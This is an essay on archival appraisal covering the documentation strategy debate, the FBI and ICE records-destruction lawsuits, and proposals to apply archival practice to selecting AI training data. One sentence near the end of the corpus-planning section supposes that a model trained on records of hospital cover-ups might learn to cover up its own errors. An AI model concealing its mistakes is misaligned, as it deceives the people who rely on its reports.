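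The institute preferred to place physicists' papers at the institutions where they had worked, rather than collect everything itself. It later promised to hand back relevant collections if the home institution opened an archive. It also put pressure on universities, including what Warnow-Blewett calls "downright shaming". Harvard had an archive with no interest in modern science, and the California Institute of Technology and MIT had no archival programme at all. By 1987 all three had solid archival programmes. The project became a permanent centre in 1965, and in the early 1970s its advisory committee fought off an attempt within the institute's governing board to close it.

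Physics after 1945 was much harder to document. Large government and industrial laboratories had no archivists and enormous backlogs, and scientists' letters had become more guarded or routine. Between late 1977 and 1981 the centre's field workers spent about eight person-years at four national laboratories of the US Department of Energy, and the centre surveyed forty of the department's other facilities. The institute, the National Science Foundation and the department shared the cost, though Warnow-Blewett doesn't give the total. The field workers built a chronology of each laboratory's work, asked what its archive should contain, and searched for the records of selected programmes and events. Because they knew what they were looking for, they could identify faults in the filing system that had stopped information from surviving. The centre turned the results into appraisal guidelines and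 a handbook for secretaries.

This is fairly good evidence that planning can change what survives, although it comes from the centre's own associate director, who fitted the history to Hackman's model afterwards. Some universities might have started archives anyway. The centre also had unusual advantages, including a permanent home and a single profession whose members mostly agreed on where the important pre-war work had been done. That agreement made selection easier but narrowed the record. Abraham (1991), in *Collection Policy or Documentation Strategy*, objects that the programme documents a scientific elite, almost entirely white men in high positions. Planners who start from honours and publications will mostly find people the profession had already recognised.

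### Route 128 and western New York

In a 1987 article, Samuels and Philip Alexander worked out a strategy for documenting the computer industry along Route 128, the ring road around Boston. Companies, archivists and researchers would analyse the gaps in the record together and coordinate what each kept. The case was hypothetical, so no company had to agree to anything, and Abraham calls the article full of "mights", "shoulds" and "ifs". It grew out of a documentation programme run by New England Archivists. Many archivists dropped out of the programme because writing the history of a topic and checking the sources held elsewhere took too long.

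The first real test of the model took place in western New York. In early 1987 the state's historical records board started a pilot project on documenting life in six counties, paid for by the National Historical Publications and Records Commission, a federal grants body. The staff needed a way to divide up "life". They found that none of the library classification systems suited a region, so they settled on fifteen broad subjects, each with a long definition.

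Richard Cox reported on the trial in 1989. According to Abraham, Cox thought the process was worth doing but found that it took far more effort and discussion than the team could manage. The team analysed the existing documentation but never produced the full plan, so the project didn't get far enough for local institutions to change what they kept. It also didn't show whether the method leads to better decisions about what to keep.

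The subject was probably too broad, and nobody in the six counties had the standing that the physics institute had among physicists. In *Documentation Strategy*, Malkmus (2008) compares five projects that archivists carried through and describes a similar pattern of early success in physics followed by difficulty with geographic projects. By 1996, she writes, many archivists had dismissed the approach as impractical.

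Narrower efforts did better. The Charles Babbage Institute, a centre for the history of computing in Minnesota, ran a strategy for software and chose MULTICS, an early system developed at MIT. MIT's archivists already had some administrative records and technical reports on it. The Babbage staff told them which laboratories and people had been involved and what kinds of records to ask for, and MIT improved its holdings. The example comes from Samuels (1991), in *Improving Our Disposition*, so the source is again a participant, but it is easy to see why the approach worked. The Babbage staff knew which records were missing, and MIT's archivists had access to them and their own reason to want them.

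### Too familiar, too expensive, too arbitrary

Abraham complained mainly that documentation strategy added little to a good collecting policy. Archivists had already heard that they should analyse their holdings, write down what they wanted, and find out what their neighbours collected. Abraham preferred the more modest approach of Judith Endelman, who studied how three institutions in Wisconsin, Minnesota and Michigan had examined their historical collections. All three were weak on tourism, agriculture, labour, recent immigrants and religion outside the mainline Protestant churches. None had collections on the Korean or Vietnam wars, though Michigan had material on the campus anti-war movement. Each institution then wrote a new collecting policy, without needing a regional committee.

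Cox (1996), in *The Archival Documentation Strategy and Its Implications*, replies that some of those who saw nothing new had confused a documentation strategy with a survey of records. Archivists doing a survey react to what they find, whereas a strategy requires them to set their aims before they look. Endelman's study partly supports both sides. Each archive found its gaps without a joint plan, but only a comparison of all three could show that they had the same gaps, and a single archive's policy doesn't usually include that comparison.

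The critics had the better evidence about cost. According to Abraham, every known documentation strategy project had depended on federal money. Hackman had said his model would not require more resources, yet one of the planning group's tasks was to seek them. The archivist Frank Boles, whom Abraham quotes, remarked that the literature "presumes archival prosperity". Boles also expected archivists to put their employers' records first, whatever a joint plan recommended. Samuels had tried to allow for this by asking no institution to take on more than its own responsibilities, but she admitted finding enough archives to house the records would be the major problem.

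Cox answered that working through masses of records without a clear aim is expensive too. That is plausible, but Cox doesn't compare the costs. An archive also must pay for planning immediately, while the waste from poor selection builds up over decades and may never appear in a budget.

Terry Cook raised a different problem when he responded to a talk by Samuels in 1991. *Documentation Strategy* asks how anyone would choose a few topics for such intensive work from thousands. Topics also overlap. A strategy for evangelicalism and a strategy for western New York would both cover an evangelical church in Buffalo, so archivists might do the same research twice and compete for the same papers. Cook thought Samuels had offered useful practical advice but no new theory of appraisal. He wanted archivists to appraise institutional records by function first, as in his own macroappraisal, and then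 use documentation strategies to find the papers of important people and groups that those records missed.

Cox says in *The Documentation Strategy and Archival Appraisal Principles* (1994) that advocates of the documentation strategy always meant it only to supplement other methods. This removes much of the disagreement about its place, but someone still has to choose the topics. Samuels had acknowledged in 1986 that this choice was political as well as intellectual, and that planners could make it only by the values and historical understanding of their own time.

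### Making the records you keep

Some archivists objected on principle to helping create the records they would later look after. The historian Howard Zinn had urged archivists in 1970 to document ordinary people, and recorded interviews were an obvious way to do it. Some archivists welcomed the interviews as a record of people missing from the files, while others suspected that archivists were making up a historical record. Abraham warned that an archivist who helps create records has an apparent conflict of interest and may no longer act impartially. Jenkinson's theory leads to a similar objection, since people interviewed for an archive can hardly avoid thinking of posterity.

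Samuels replied in 1991 that some activities leave no records unless somebody intervenes. An archive of a dance company needs film of the dances. Universities produce plenty of paper when they change a curriculum, but little that shows what happens in a classroom. An archivist who keeps only what the offices produced ends up with the administrators' version of the university. Samuels suggested that archivists identify these gaps and plan how to fill them, but leave the interviewing or filming to others. This reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because whoever commissions an interview influences what it covers. The physics centre was more cautious than Hackman's model. It asked for interviews and autobiographies, but it didn't formally ask physicists to create new kinds of working records.

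The objection seems strongest when later readers can't tell that an archive commissioned a record. If an interview carries its date, the interviewer's name and the questions, a historian can allow for hindsight and for what the interviewer hoped to hear. The physicist can also contradict the interviewer or refuse to answer. Synthetic documents, the nearest equivalent in a training corpus, lack that check because they involve no witness.

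### From topics to functions

Patricia Aronsson chaired the 1984 conference session at which Hackman and Samuels first presented their idea. She foresaw several of its difficulties in comments she sent them a few weeks before the meeting, which Hackman (2009) quotes in *The Origins of Documentation Strategies in Context*. She doubted that an archivist would have the influence to bring such a varied group together, or that the people who created records would be interested. She also asked why a strategy had to involve several institutions, when a college archivist could plan the record of one college.

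In 1991 Samuels described institutional functional analysis, in which archivists list what an institution does before they look at its offices and files. She derived seven functions of colleges and universities from the literature on higher education: conferring credentials, conveying knowledge, promoting socialisation, conducting research, sustaining the institution, providing public service and promoting culture. The archivist then asks what would document each function. Official files document little of how knowledge is conveyed, so the archivist has to go to teachers and students.

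One archivist can begin this kind of analysis without a committee. Samuels kept documentation strategies as a separate technique for coordinating several institutions. She also argued that archivists should stop guessing what future researchers will want, because a record of everything an institution does is the best preparation for questions nobody can predict.

Cook had prepared a harsher commentary but had to soften it when he saw how much Samuels had changed her position. He still wanted to know where the functions came from. If they come from the institution's official mandate, the archivist has more than personal taste to go on. If the planners make them up, he suggested, they may just be topics under another name, and he asked how the function "to evangelize" differed from the topic of evangelicalism. Samuels's seven functions seem to fall between the two, since she took them from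 the way universities describe themselves but chose the list herself.

In 2009, Hackman wrote that archivists had made only limited direct use of his model. He had been too optimistic that other organisations would do for their fields what the physics institute had done for physics, and most archivists had continued to appraise alone. He thought functional analysis had offered more in the short term because it required less cooperation. But its pioneers had written almost entirely for other archivists, and he regretted not putting more emphasis in his own work on influencing the people who create records.

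### Planning a corpus from its purpose

Suppose a developer wants a model that admits its mistakes. The usual approach would be to score the pages in a crawl and keep more of those in which someone admits an error. A developer who planned the corpus would start with situations, such as a nurse giving the wrong dose, a programmer taking down a website, or a scientist finding a fault in a published result. For each one, the developer would decide what a good record should include, then check whether the crawl had it. The crawl would probably have plenty of polished corporate apologies and a fair number of engineers' reports on failures, but hardly any accounts of the nurse telling a supervisor what happened. A filter that scores pages one at a time can't reveal this gap. Having found it, the developer could ask hospitals for anonymised reports, pay nurses to write accounts, or leave the gap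 and document it.

A collection can hold many pages on a topic and still cover it narrowly, so counting pages by topic isn't enough. The State Historical Society of Wisconsin had a reputation for rich holdings on religion, and a survey did find many records. But Samuels reports that they came from only three denominations, and that 90% were baptismal and marriage records. A pretraining corpus could likewise contain millions of pages about mistakes, drawn from a few sources and mostly of one or two kinds.

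The archival trials suggest keeping such a plan narrow and involving people who know the subject from the inside. A plan to cover everything a model should learn about good conduct would resemble the western New York trial more than the MULTICS one. A developer has one advantage over the archivists, because it controls its own training mix and doesn't need dozens of institutions to agree on it. It would still need permission to use unpublished records, and hospitals have good reasons to refuse. People may also find it harder to agree on the aim. Physicists could name the leading laboratories of the 1930s without much dispute, but nurses, patients and hospital lawyers may disagree about what an honest admission of a mistake should include.

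None of these trials tested whether a planned archive served its readers better than an unplanned one would have, for instance by having historians answer the same questions from each. Even if planned archives do serve readers better, they might not make good training data. Archivists documenting how hospitals handle errors would rightly keep records of both cover-ups and confessions, but a model trained on those records might learn to cover up errors as well as to admit them.

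## Case histories: when archivists had to justify their decisions

A plan lets outsiders see what archivists intend to keep. Outsiders who want to contest a particular decision to destroy records also need to hear about it in time, learn the reasons for it, and have somebody to complain to. National archives differ in how well they meet these needs, and two American lawsuits about forty years apart show how much they matter.

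### Three national archives in 2003

Marshall's (2006) dissertation, *Accounting for Disposition*, compared how the national archives of the United States, Canada and Australia documented their appraisals. She analysed the documents each one produced and interviewed the archivists who did the appraisals. The dissertation describes practice in the summer and autumn of 2003.

All three archives documented appraisal at three levels. The top level was policies explaining why and how they appraised records, and the second was standing schedules for routine paperwork, such as payroll files. All three archives published both on their websites. The third level covered records specific to one agency. In all three countries, the public could get the documents authorizing disposal of these records, but they gave only the outcome. The reasons were in other documents, which were harder to get.

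| | United States | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the reasons were | A dossier for each schedule, with the archives' appraisal memo | An appraisal report by the archives | Largely in papers written by the agency that held the records |
| Whether the public could read them | Yes, sometimes through a freedom of information request | Only after officials had reviewed them under access and privacy laws | Only with the agency's permission |
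| Whether the public could comment first | Yes, by law | No law or policy required it | No law required it, but the archives consulted as a matter of policy |

In the United States at the time, people who wanted to comment on a proposed schedule had 45 days to ask for a copy, and then 30 days from the date it was sent to submit their views.

The Canadian archives had a database of every disposal authority since 1936. Its archivists used the database to check earlier decisions, and the archives planned to open parts of it to the public. The Australian archives had gone furthest in seeking opinions voluntarily. They set up a framework for consulting historians in 2001, but soon found that outsiders couldn't follow the paperwork, which one of their archivists called "opaque". They later identified 25 broad functions of government and 272 narrower ones, ranked them by importance, and asked agencies,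 historians, genealogists and their own staff for their views. Some feared that the ranking would favour big agencies over small ones. The archives replied that it would only inform decisions, and dropped the name "macro-appraisal" because people thought it sounded rigid.

### Marshall's guidelines

From this comparison Marshall drew up six general requirements for documenting appraisal in public archives:

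1. Archivists should document appraisal at several levels. A general account should explain what appraisal is, the legal and professional grounds for it, and the thinking behind the institution's approach. Further documents should justify decisions about routine records common to many agencies, and about the records of each individual agency.
2. They should revise the documentation whenever they change how they appraise.
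3. They should write as much as the institution can keep up. If they write too little, they can't account for their decisions. If they write too much, the work slows down and agencies waiting for permission to destroy records lose patience.
4. They should write for everyone with a stake in the archives, which includes their colleagues, the agencies, researchers, archivists elsewhere and the public.
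5. They should use language that a layperson can understand, and define professional terms.
6. They should make the documentation easy to get. This means agreeing on which documents are essential and actively promoting access to them.

She also wanted the documents to show that archivists had considered four kinds of accountability. Legal accountability covers the laws on disposal, including the one that gives the archives its powers. Institutional accountability covers the archives' own policies, procedures and strategies. Professional accountability means following good practice and professional ethics. Cultural and historical accountability means considering what the records contribute to a society's collective memory.

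The three archives had documented the first two kinds explicitly. Marshall found professional accountability "nebulous", and the archives had defined cultural and historical value less well, though it came up often in their documents. So they were best at showing that they had the authority to decide and had followed their procedures. They were vaguer about why particular records mattered, which is what most objectors want to argue about.

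Marshall judged the documentation at all three institutions adequate for holding archivists to account, though she thought each could make it clearer. She had planned to send the guidelines to archivists there for criticism but dropped that stage, so they are an untested starting point. She didn't make public comment a condition of accountability, but she argued that an archive that invites comments should record how they affected the decision.

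### The FBI's field office files

In 1946 the National Archives agreed that the FBI could destroy the closed investigative files of its field offices. It approved two more requests, in 1975 and 1976, neither longer than about 150 words. The FBI's reason in 1975 was that the files no longer had enough "reference or evidentiary value". In 1976 its reason was that headquarters kept the originals, duplicates or summaries.

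Nothing in the later court opinions suggests that anyone told the public about these requests beforehand. Historians and journalists who asked for FBI documents under the freedom of information law learned that the bureau had reportedly destroyed them. In June 1979 a group of organisations and individuals sued. According to the American Historical Association, they included the Quaker American Friends Service Committee and *The Nation* magazine. Other plaintiffs had been targets of FBI investigations and thought the files might contain evidence that the bureau had broken the law.

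Judge Harold Greene (not the archivist Mark Greene) wrote in *American Friends Service Committee v. Webster* (1980) that no National Archives employee had seen a single FBI file in the thirty years the agency had been approving these requests. Some of its staff testified that they could judge the requests without looking at the records, which he found "wholly incredible". Other government witnesses explained, more believably, that J. Edgar Hoover's FBI did not let outsiders see its files, so the archivists had not bothered to ask.

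(Judge Greene slightly overstated this. According to a history of the dispute that the archives later prepared for the court, its staff looked at samples before approving the 1946 request. But the FBI had supplied the samples.)

The archivists had also wrongly assumed that the field office files more or less duplicated those at headquarters. Headquarters received summaries, while the field offices usually had the only copies of surveillance logs, wiretap records and informants' own words. Field offices forwarded whatever would help the FBI enforce the law and make decisions, and made no effort to pass on material that might interest a historian or support a claim against the bureau.

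Judge Greene stopped the destruction and gave the two agencies ninety days to produce a proper plan. More than a year later they had taken no significant action, so in June 1981 he issued a much more detailed order, which gave archivists access to the files.

The government appealed and won on some points. Wald, Ginsburg and Van Pelt (1983), in *American Friends Service Committee, et al. v. William H. Webster*, held that the law did not require archivists to inspect records before approving their destruction, although Judge Greene could order inspections as a remedy in this case. They also rejected his finding that the agencies had tainted a 1977 schedule for headquarters files by discussing how much work freedom of information requests would create.

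But the judges agreed with him that somebody had to give reasons. The 1975 request only repeated part of the legal test. The 1976 request didn't explain which documents the FBI copied to headquarters and which it only summarised, or why a summary would do. The judges found the 1977 schedule's criteria sensible, but faulted it for ignoring the legal rights of people the FBI had investigated, giving no reason for treating telexes and memos as worthless once their substance was in another document, and leaving 18 classes of file out of the normal rules without explanation.

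The agencies had published no proposal for the plaintiffs to respond to and had given almost no reasons for them to dispute. The plaintiffs succeeded because Congress had allowed agencies to destroy records only if the records lack enough "administrative, legal, research, or other value" to justify keeping them. The government argued that these words were too vague for a court to apply. Wald and colleagues disagreed, and accepted that the law protected the interests of researchers and people affected by the FBI's work. The thin paperwork then counted against the agencies, because a court may not supply reasons that officials never gave.

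Eleven days after Judge Greene's ruling, a CIA lawyer sent the decision to the agency's head of records with a memo, *Records Management* (1980), warning that it could be significant for the CIA too.

### Sampling 25 million files

The reappraisal went ahead while the appeal was pending. A team of seventeen from the National Archives started intensive work in March 1981 and had until November to appraise about 25 million case files held at headquarters, 59 field offices and 12 posts abroad. The team described its methods in *Appraisal of the Records of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (1981), by the National Archives and Records Service, as the National Archives was then called.

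The FBI arranged its files in 214 classes, mostly by type of offence; kidnapping was class 7. The team picked a random starting point in each class and took files at regular intervals, generally taking more from larger classes. A strictly proportional sample would have included hardly any files from some classes, so the team took at least 35 from every class with 1,500 or more, and between 5 and 20 from smaller ones. It read nearly 18,000 files, about a third of them at headquarters and the rest mainly in seven field offices.

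Archivists filled in a sheet for each file, recording its size, dates, document types and any sign of wiretaps or similar techniques. They also rated its research potential as high, medium, low or none. A file rated high could be used on its own as a primary historical source, while one rated low mattered only alongside other files in its class.

A statistician drew up a table showing how much the team could infer from these samples. Suppose a tenth of the files in a large class are worth keeping. The chance that a random sample of 35 will contain none of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself 35 times, or about 2.5%. So if an archivist finds nothing of value in 35 files, it is fairly safe to conclude that less than a tenth of the class is valuable. (The team's text claims the same confidence after finding one valuable file in 35, which is a mistake. If a tenth of the class were valuable, the sample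 would contain one or none about 12% of the time.)

Samples this small often miss rare items, and spot checks of what a web filter removes would have the same weakness. If only one file in a hundred is valuable, a sample of 35 will contain no valuable files about 70% of the time. The team therefore also compiled a list of exceptional cases to keep regardless of what happened to the rest of their class. It wrote to more than 500 history departments, societies, scholars and journalists for suggestions and got about 200 replies. The report gives the length of the final list as 3,000 cases on one page and 4,000 on another.

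Many people suspected that the government would not conduct the review honestly, so the team took precautions. A computer chose the file numbers, and the FBI didn't see them until the morning the archivists came for the files. Archivists watched staff take each file off the shelf, and locked any unfinished ones overnight in cabinets they had brought. The review still wasn't fully independent of the FBI, which redacted grand jury testimony, tax information, some wiretap material and informants' names before the archivists could read anything.

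Only 26.5% of the files had any research potential, and 0.9% were rated high. Research potential was more common in security files (37.3%) than in criminal files (23.5%). Thickness was the best single predictor of a file's value, and two thirds of the files were less than a quarter of an inch thick.

The team also tried to check the disputed claim about duplication by comparing field office files with their headquarters counterparts. It identified 968 pairs but could find and read fewer than 200 of the field office files, because so many of the others were gone. Of the pairs it compared, 60% had the same rating, and where the ratings differed, the headquarters file was usually rated higher. This result counts somewhat against Judge Greene's view that field office files were the better source for historians. But the comparison covers only files that survived, and two files can get the same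 rating while containing different information.

The archives proposed to keep about 50,000 cubic feet of records, roughly a sixth of the total. More than half of this came from the field offices, whose files the FBI had previously been allowed to destroy. After submitting the report, the team's director had it checked, found 20 substantive errors in the schedule, and sent the court a corrected version. According to a later National Archives record, the judge accepted a final schedule in September 1986, more than seven years after the lawsuit began.

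Bradsher (1988), in *The FBI Records Appraisal*, calls the FBI appraisal the most extensive and expensive that federal archivists had ever carried out, so it could hardly become routine. *Appraisal and the FBI Files Case* (1986) concludes that archivists should reconsider putting the government's need for evidence, the first of Schellenberg's two kinds of value, ahead of the public's need for information.

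### Immigration detention records

In the second dispute, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains immigrants, asked in October 2015 for permission to destroy various detention records after set periods. By then, federal law required the archives to publish such proposals and invite comments. Judge Amit Mehta traced the case's history in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2021).

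ICE first proposed to keep its reviews of deaths in custody permanently. The appraiser at the National Archives replied that the reviews did not document significant actions of federal officials, the rights of US citizens or the national experience, and suggested keeping them for around fifty years. ICE then changed its proposal to twenty years.

The appraiser recommended approval in a four-page memo in June 2017. He or she wrote that five kinds of record, including the death reviews and the files on detainees held in segregation, had "little or no research value", without explaining why, and didn't assess the research value of the files on sexual abuse.

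The archives published the proposal that July and received about 25,000 comments, a record number. An American Civil Liberties Union petition accounted for 23,758 of them. Twenty-eight members of Congress wrote that future scholars would need the records to understand how the country had treated immigrants. Others pointed out that researchers were already using such records to document abuse.

The archives lengthened several retention periods and divided the death reviews into two overlapping sets kept by different ICE offices. ICE would now have to keep one of these sets permanently. The archives' staff now thought that set had "high potential research value", although all the death reviews had been dismissed in the memo two years earlier.

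The archives published the revised schedule in June 2019 and asked for comments again. Two professors at Durham University in England sent a paper they had based on ICE documents, and warned that destroying such records would damage research in their field. A group of New York archivists objected to keeping summaries in place of original files. The archives answered that it expected research use to be "more contemporary rather than many years into the future", and that its policy ranked records of high-level decisions above "inclusive perspectives". It approved the schedule in December.

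The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) and others sued. In March 2021, Judge Mehta set aside the approval for five of the six disputed types of records.

| Records | Kept for, in ICE's 2015 proposal | Kept for, in the approved schedule | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse and assault files | 20 years | 25 years | Set aside |
| Death reviews | Permanently | 20 years for one set, permanently for the other | Set aside for the 20-year set |
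| Segregation case files | 3 years | 7 years | Set aside |
| Calls to the detention hotline | 5 years | 7 years | Set aside |
| Weekly monitoring reports | 3 years | 3 years | Set aside |
| Escape reports | 7 years | 7 years | Upheld |

The archives accepted that it had to consider research value but denied that it had to explain its view of every factor in public. Judge Mehta wrote that he might have agreed if nobody had raised research value. But many people had, so the archives had to answer them, and its sentence about contemporary use gave a conclusion without reasons. The archives' own policy was for appraisers to look at how researchers currently used the records and try to infer how they might use them later, but nothing in the file showed that anybody had done so.

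This depended heavily on the comments. The appraiser had given the escape reports the same verdict, "little or no research value", again without explanation, but that part of the schedule stood because no commenter had specifically argued that the reports were useful for research.

The CREW plaintiffs therefore had much more to work with than those in the FBI case: a published proposal, a memo with reasons they could criticise, an agency that had to answer them, and a court that could check whether it had done so. Even so, they won only another round of appraisal. In the accompanying *Order* (Mehta, 2021), the judge sent the schedule back for "further consideration" of research value but did not require anyone to keep the records.

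He did suggest what the archives should think about. One of their own guides described how the government had lost many files on enforcement of the Chinese Exclusion Act, partly because some people thought they had little future value. Historians would now consider those files priceless. He also asked the archives to check what the originals contained that the summaries did not, a problem Wald and colleagues had raised in 1983.

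In May 2021 the transparency group Open the Government cited the ruling in a letter asking the Department of Homeland Security to withdraw other schedules, including one for misconduct files at the border agency (Open the Government, 2021). The American Historical Association, which signed the letter, reported that officials were still considering their next steps.

### Decisions that nobody contests

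Disputes on this scale are unusual. The archivists Marshall interviewed in Washington said that people seldom asked for a copy of a proposed schedule and commented even less often. Most requests and comments came from two or three individuals. The archivists mostly concluded that the public wasn't interested, and one recalled disappointing results when the archives had sought opinions.

That may be true, but the Australian experience suggests that hard-to-read documents are also part of the reason. The detention records attracted attention because immigration was already a major political issue and a large organisation ran a petition. Files like those of the Cadet Nurse Corps, whose value became clear only decades later, are unlikely to involve a major political issue or prompt a petition.

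A stock phrase is usually enough to justify a decision if nobody objects. The FBI's phrase of 1975 and the appraiser's of 2017 both restate part of the legal test in the negative. Judge Mehta quoted an earlier ruling that the duty to explain a decision and answer comments isn't "particularly demanding", so a few paragraphs of plausible reasoning might well have saved the whole ICE schedule.

Archivists also still depend heavily on what agencies tell them, and they may approve the destruction of records they have never seen. When the appraiser asked whether permanent records elsewhere covered sexual assaults in detention, ICE named its case management system. The archives then justified destroying several kinds of record partly by saying that other records contained the same information. Judge Mehta didn't rule on whether that was true.

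Outside approval doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Until 1970, a joint committee of Congress had to review proposals to destroy federal records. Wald and colleagues note that Congress gave the job to the archivists after committee members admitted that for years they had no idea what they were approving.

Marshall separates whether archivists have explained a decision from whether they got it right, because there is often a respectable case for the opposite choice. In the FBI reappraisal, for example, the team published its sampling method, its definitions and its results for each class of file, and consulted historians before finishing. But its ratings were the opinions of seventeen people in 1981 about what later researchers would want. In the classes they thought least useful, they proposed to keep little more than a sample. A historian who disagrees can find out how they reached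 that view, but can't recover the files the FBI later destroyed.

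## The argument that archival lessons apply to training data

The idea that AI developers should learn from archivists comes mainly from a handful of papers published since 2020. Most are by researchers who study fairness and the social effects of technology, and who say little about alignment. The researchers agree that choosing text involves judging whose words matter, but disagree about which stage of the work most needs to change.

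### Collecting on purpose

Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, place ways of gathering data on a scale by how much anyone supervises them. At the laissez-faire end, developers take whatever is online, as when companies trained face recognition on photographs from Flickr. The Hoover archives in California are at the interventionist end, because their curators collect material on the wars and revolutions of the twentieth century and reject what doesn't fit. Community archives, in which a group documents itself, are in between. Jo and Gebru think the right point on the scale depends on the project, but that most machine learning is too close to the laissez-faire end.

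Jo and Gebru give two reasons for developers to intervene when data is collected, rather than only rebalancing a dataset afterwards. First, an accurate sample of an unequal world reproduces the inequality. Software that learned word meanings from historical books, for example, also picked up stereotypes about Asian people. Second, some information is never recorded or is destroyed, and rebalancing can't restore it. Gestapo officers burned their records at the end of the Second World War, and in the United Arab Emirates a stigma discourages women from photographing their faces.

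Jo and Gebru group their lessons under five headings. For inclusivity, they recommend starting with a mission statement. The Schlesinger Library at Radcliffe, for example, exists to document women's lives, so its staff know what to look for. Dataset makers more often start with what is easy to download. From titles alone, Jo and Gebru counted at least seven papers on Twitter, five on other "social media" text and nine on online news at a single 2019 language technology conference.

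As a model for consent, Jo and Gebru point to Mukurtu, a platform where Indigenous communities upload their own material, describe it in their own words and decide who may see it. Machine learning projects also ask the public for help, but they usually have people pick from a fixed list of labels. To address power, Jo and Gebru suggest consortia like those libraries use to share costs and holdings. They admit that library consortia have drawn complaints about bureaucracy and new imbalances between members, and that technology companies may refuse to share data they profit from.

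To make selection transparent, Jo and Gebru want developers to record how they choose data as well as what they choose, and to involve more than one person. At the Hoover archives, committees set the mission and then write a more specific collecting policy. Curators appraise each body of material for fit, rarity, authenticity and future value. Staff then go through the folders or documents and may discard some because they are irrelevant or raise privacy concerns. Jo and Gebru call such layers of review "unheard of" in machine learning.

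The fifth heading, ethics and privacy, depends on professional bodies. Jo and Gebru argue that full-time data collectors who could lose their membership for breaking a code of ethics would find it easier to resist an employer's pressure to cut corners. This is probably their weakest lesson, because the National Archives staff who let the FBI destroy its files were also full-time professionals, and it took a lawsuit to change their practice.

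Jo and Gebru then apply this to WebText, the corpus OpenAI built from links on Reddit. A 2013 survey found that American Reddit users were more likely than other people to be male, young and urban. Jo and Gebru propose a second dataset of English as spoken by Americans who seldom write online. Its makers would look for community archives that already hold such material, send staff or self-service kits to rural areas and multi-ethnic neighbourhoods, and record oral histories. A committee with outside experts would rule on sensitive and extremist text. The proposal amounts to a documentation strategy and would probably be as expensive as one.

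Jo and Gebru also draft a mission statement for WebText, which shows how easily such documents go wrong. It describes the corpus as "completely non-interventionist" apart from the minimum number of votes and the removal of Wikipedia. Although the statement is meant to explain the selection, it omits a third exclusion that they had already mentioned, a blocklist of forums with sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content. Of the three, the blocklist is the most plainly based on values.

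### Filtering as appraisal

Jo and Gebru wrote about machine learning in general, including face recognition. Desai and colleagues apply the comparison to pretraining corpora, which they call informal archives, and treat filtering as a form of appraisal. They mostly accept that developers will keep using web crawls, so they focus more on how developers filter the text than on how they might collect it differently.

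They also argue that a corpus has effects beyond any one model. For example, a few academic researchers made BookCorpus to train a model that compared sentences. It became a standard training dataset after Google researchers reused it for BERT, an influential early language model, and others copied them. Critics later found problematic content and likely copyright violations in it. Its makers no longer distribute it, but copies still circulate.

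To show how much discretion developers have, Desai and colleagues compare four well-known corpora.

| Corpus and makers | Test of quality | Offensive text | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText, OpenAI | Enough votes on Reddit | Blocklist | Not covered in public documents |
| The Pile, volunteers who later formed EleutherAI | Standard tool for Common Crawl text, no filter for other sources | Mostly documented and left in | Makers stressed that all the text was public |
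| ROOTS, a workshop of more than 1,000 researchers from 60 countries | Rules against repetition, page code and search-engine bait | Documents with a high ratio of flagged words dropped, language by language | Email addresses, social media handles and IP addresses removed |
| Dolma, the Allen Institute | Rules, some taken from earlier corpora | Different filters for different sources | Email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses removed, and removal requests accepted |

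The four teams solved similar problems differently, and they could not have used a benchmark to determine which solution was right. ROOTS came closest to what Jo and Gebru wanted. Its team set out to build a corpus around explicit values, covered 59 languages and took some contributions from communities. But they relied on lists of flagged words to handle offensive text, because nobody could read the whole corpus.

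Archivists who look after colonial records handle such text differently. They consult experts and members of the groups that the records insult, then mark or annotate the offensive passages. Archivists also judge privacy by context. A filter can find a phone number, but it can't tell whether a woman who described her miscarriage on a support forum in 2009 expected anyone outside the forum to read her post. Desai and colleagues suggest that communities could help set criteria for toxicity or quality, which engineers would then build into automated filters. This is more practical than having a committee review documents, although the engineers would still have to turn the criteria into labels and thresholds.

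Schoenebeck and Conway had already proposed archival appraisal theory as a framework for data preservation in *Data and Power* (2020). Desai and colleagues cite them when naming documentation, transparency and participation as the priorities. Preserving data is much closer to archival work than training on it is, because people who choose what data to preserve are deciding what others will be able to consult.

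### Provenance and ownership

AI researchers in the Data Provenance Initiative already trace the sources and licences of training datasets, partly to help developers avoid intellectual property disputes. Archival scholars have criticised the initiative for reducing provenance to who holds the rights. Its papers mostly treat authenticity as an unbroken trail back to a source and a creator as someone who can grant a licence, and they hardly mention the people who labelled the data.

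Archivists used to define provenance in a similarly narrow way, as the link between a body of records and its one creator, but many now include far more. For example, the fur trader Johann Steinbruck kept a journal on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. A record of rights might name Steinbruck and perhaps his employer, the North West Company. A fuller account would mention that Aboriginal communities already wrote on birchbark and that Steinbruck had married an Aboriginal woman. It would also include the family who kept the journal and the editors and translators who turned it into a coffee-table book in 1999. For a training corpus, the equivalent would include the people the texts describe and the workers who rated examples for the quality filter.

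The criticism is fair to the extent that developers present a licence check as a full account of where their data came from. But developers can finish answering the initiative's narrower question. They can often identify the rights holder, and they have a reason to do so because the rights holder may sue. Tracing the broader kind of provenance has no obvious stopping point, and few developers would attempt it for billions of pages. It seems more feasible for a few dozen major sources and for the labels and word lists that the filters rely on.

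Critics of the initiative also doubt that a documentation standard is enough, because somebody has to investigate the sources and interpret what they find. They would like AI companies to employ "data archivists" to do this work. Pejathaya (2026), in *New Open-Access Article*, summarises an argument by Frances Corry of the University of Pittsburgh that archives could in turn borrow AI's dataset documentation to tell users the story behind a collection.

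### A corpus has no reader

All these proposals assume that a training corpus is enough like an archive for the lessons to apply. The biggest difference is that people read an archive, whereas a model learns to imitate its corpus. This difference weakened Jenkinson's argument as a case for training on everything, and it also casts doubt on annotating offensive records in a corpus. An archivist who puts a warning on a racist letter relies on the reader to take it into account, but an experiment would be needed to find out whether a warning changes what a model learns from the letter. A model might also need only a few such letters to recognise racism, or might do better with descriptions of them.

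Developers, unlike archivists, can also measure what a text does. In *Predictive Data Selection*, Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) start from the finding that models which predict certain texts better also tend to score better on tests in related subjects. They look for texts where this relationship is strong and train a small classifier to find more like them. In their experiments with models of 3 billion parameters, this worked significantly better than two widely used selection methods. The method doesn't consider who wrote a page or who might want to read it. Developers could in principle select for honesty in the same way if they had an agreed test of it.

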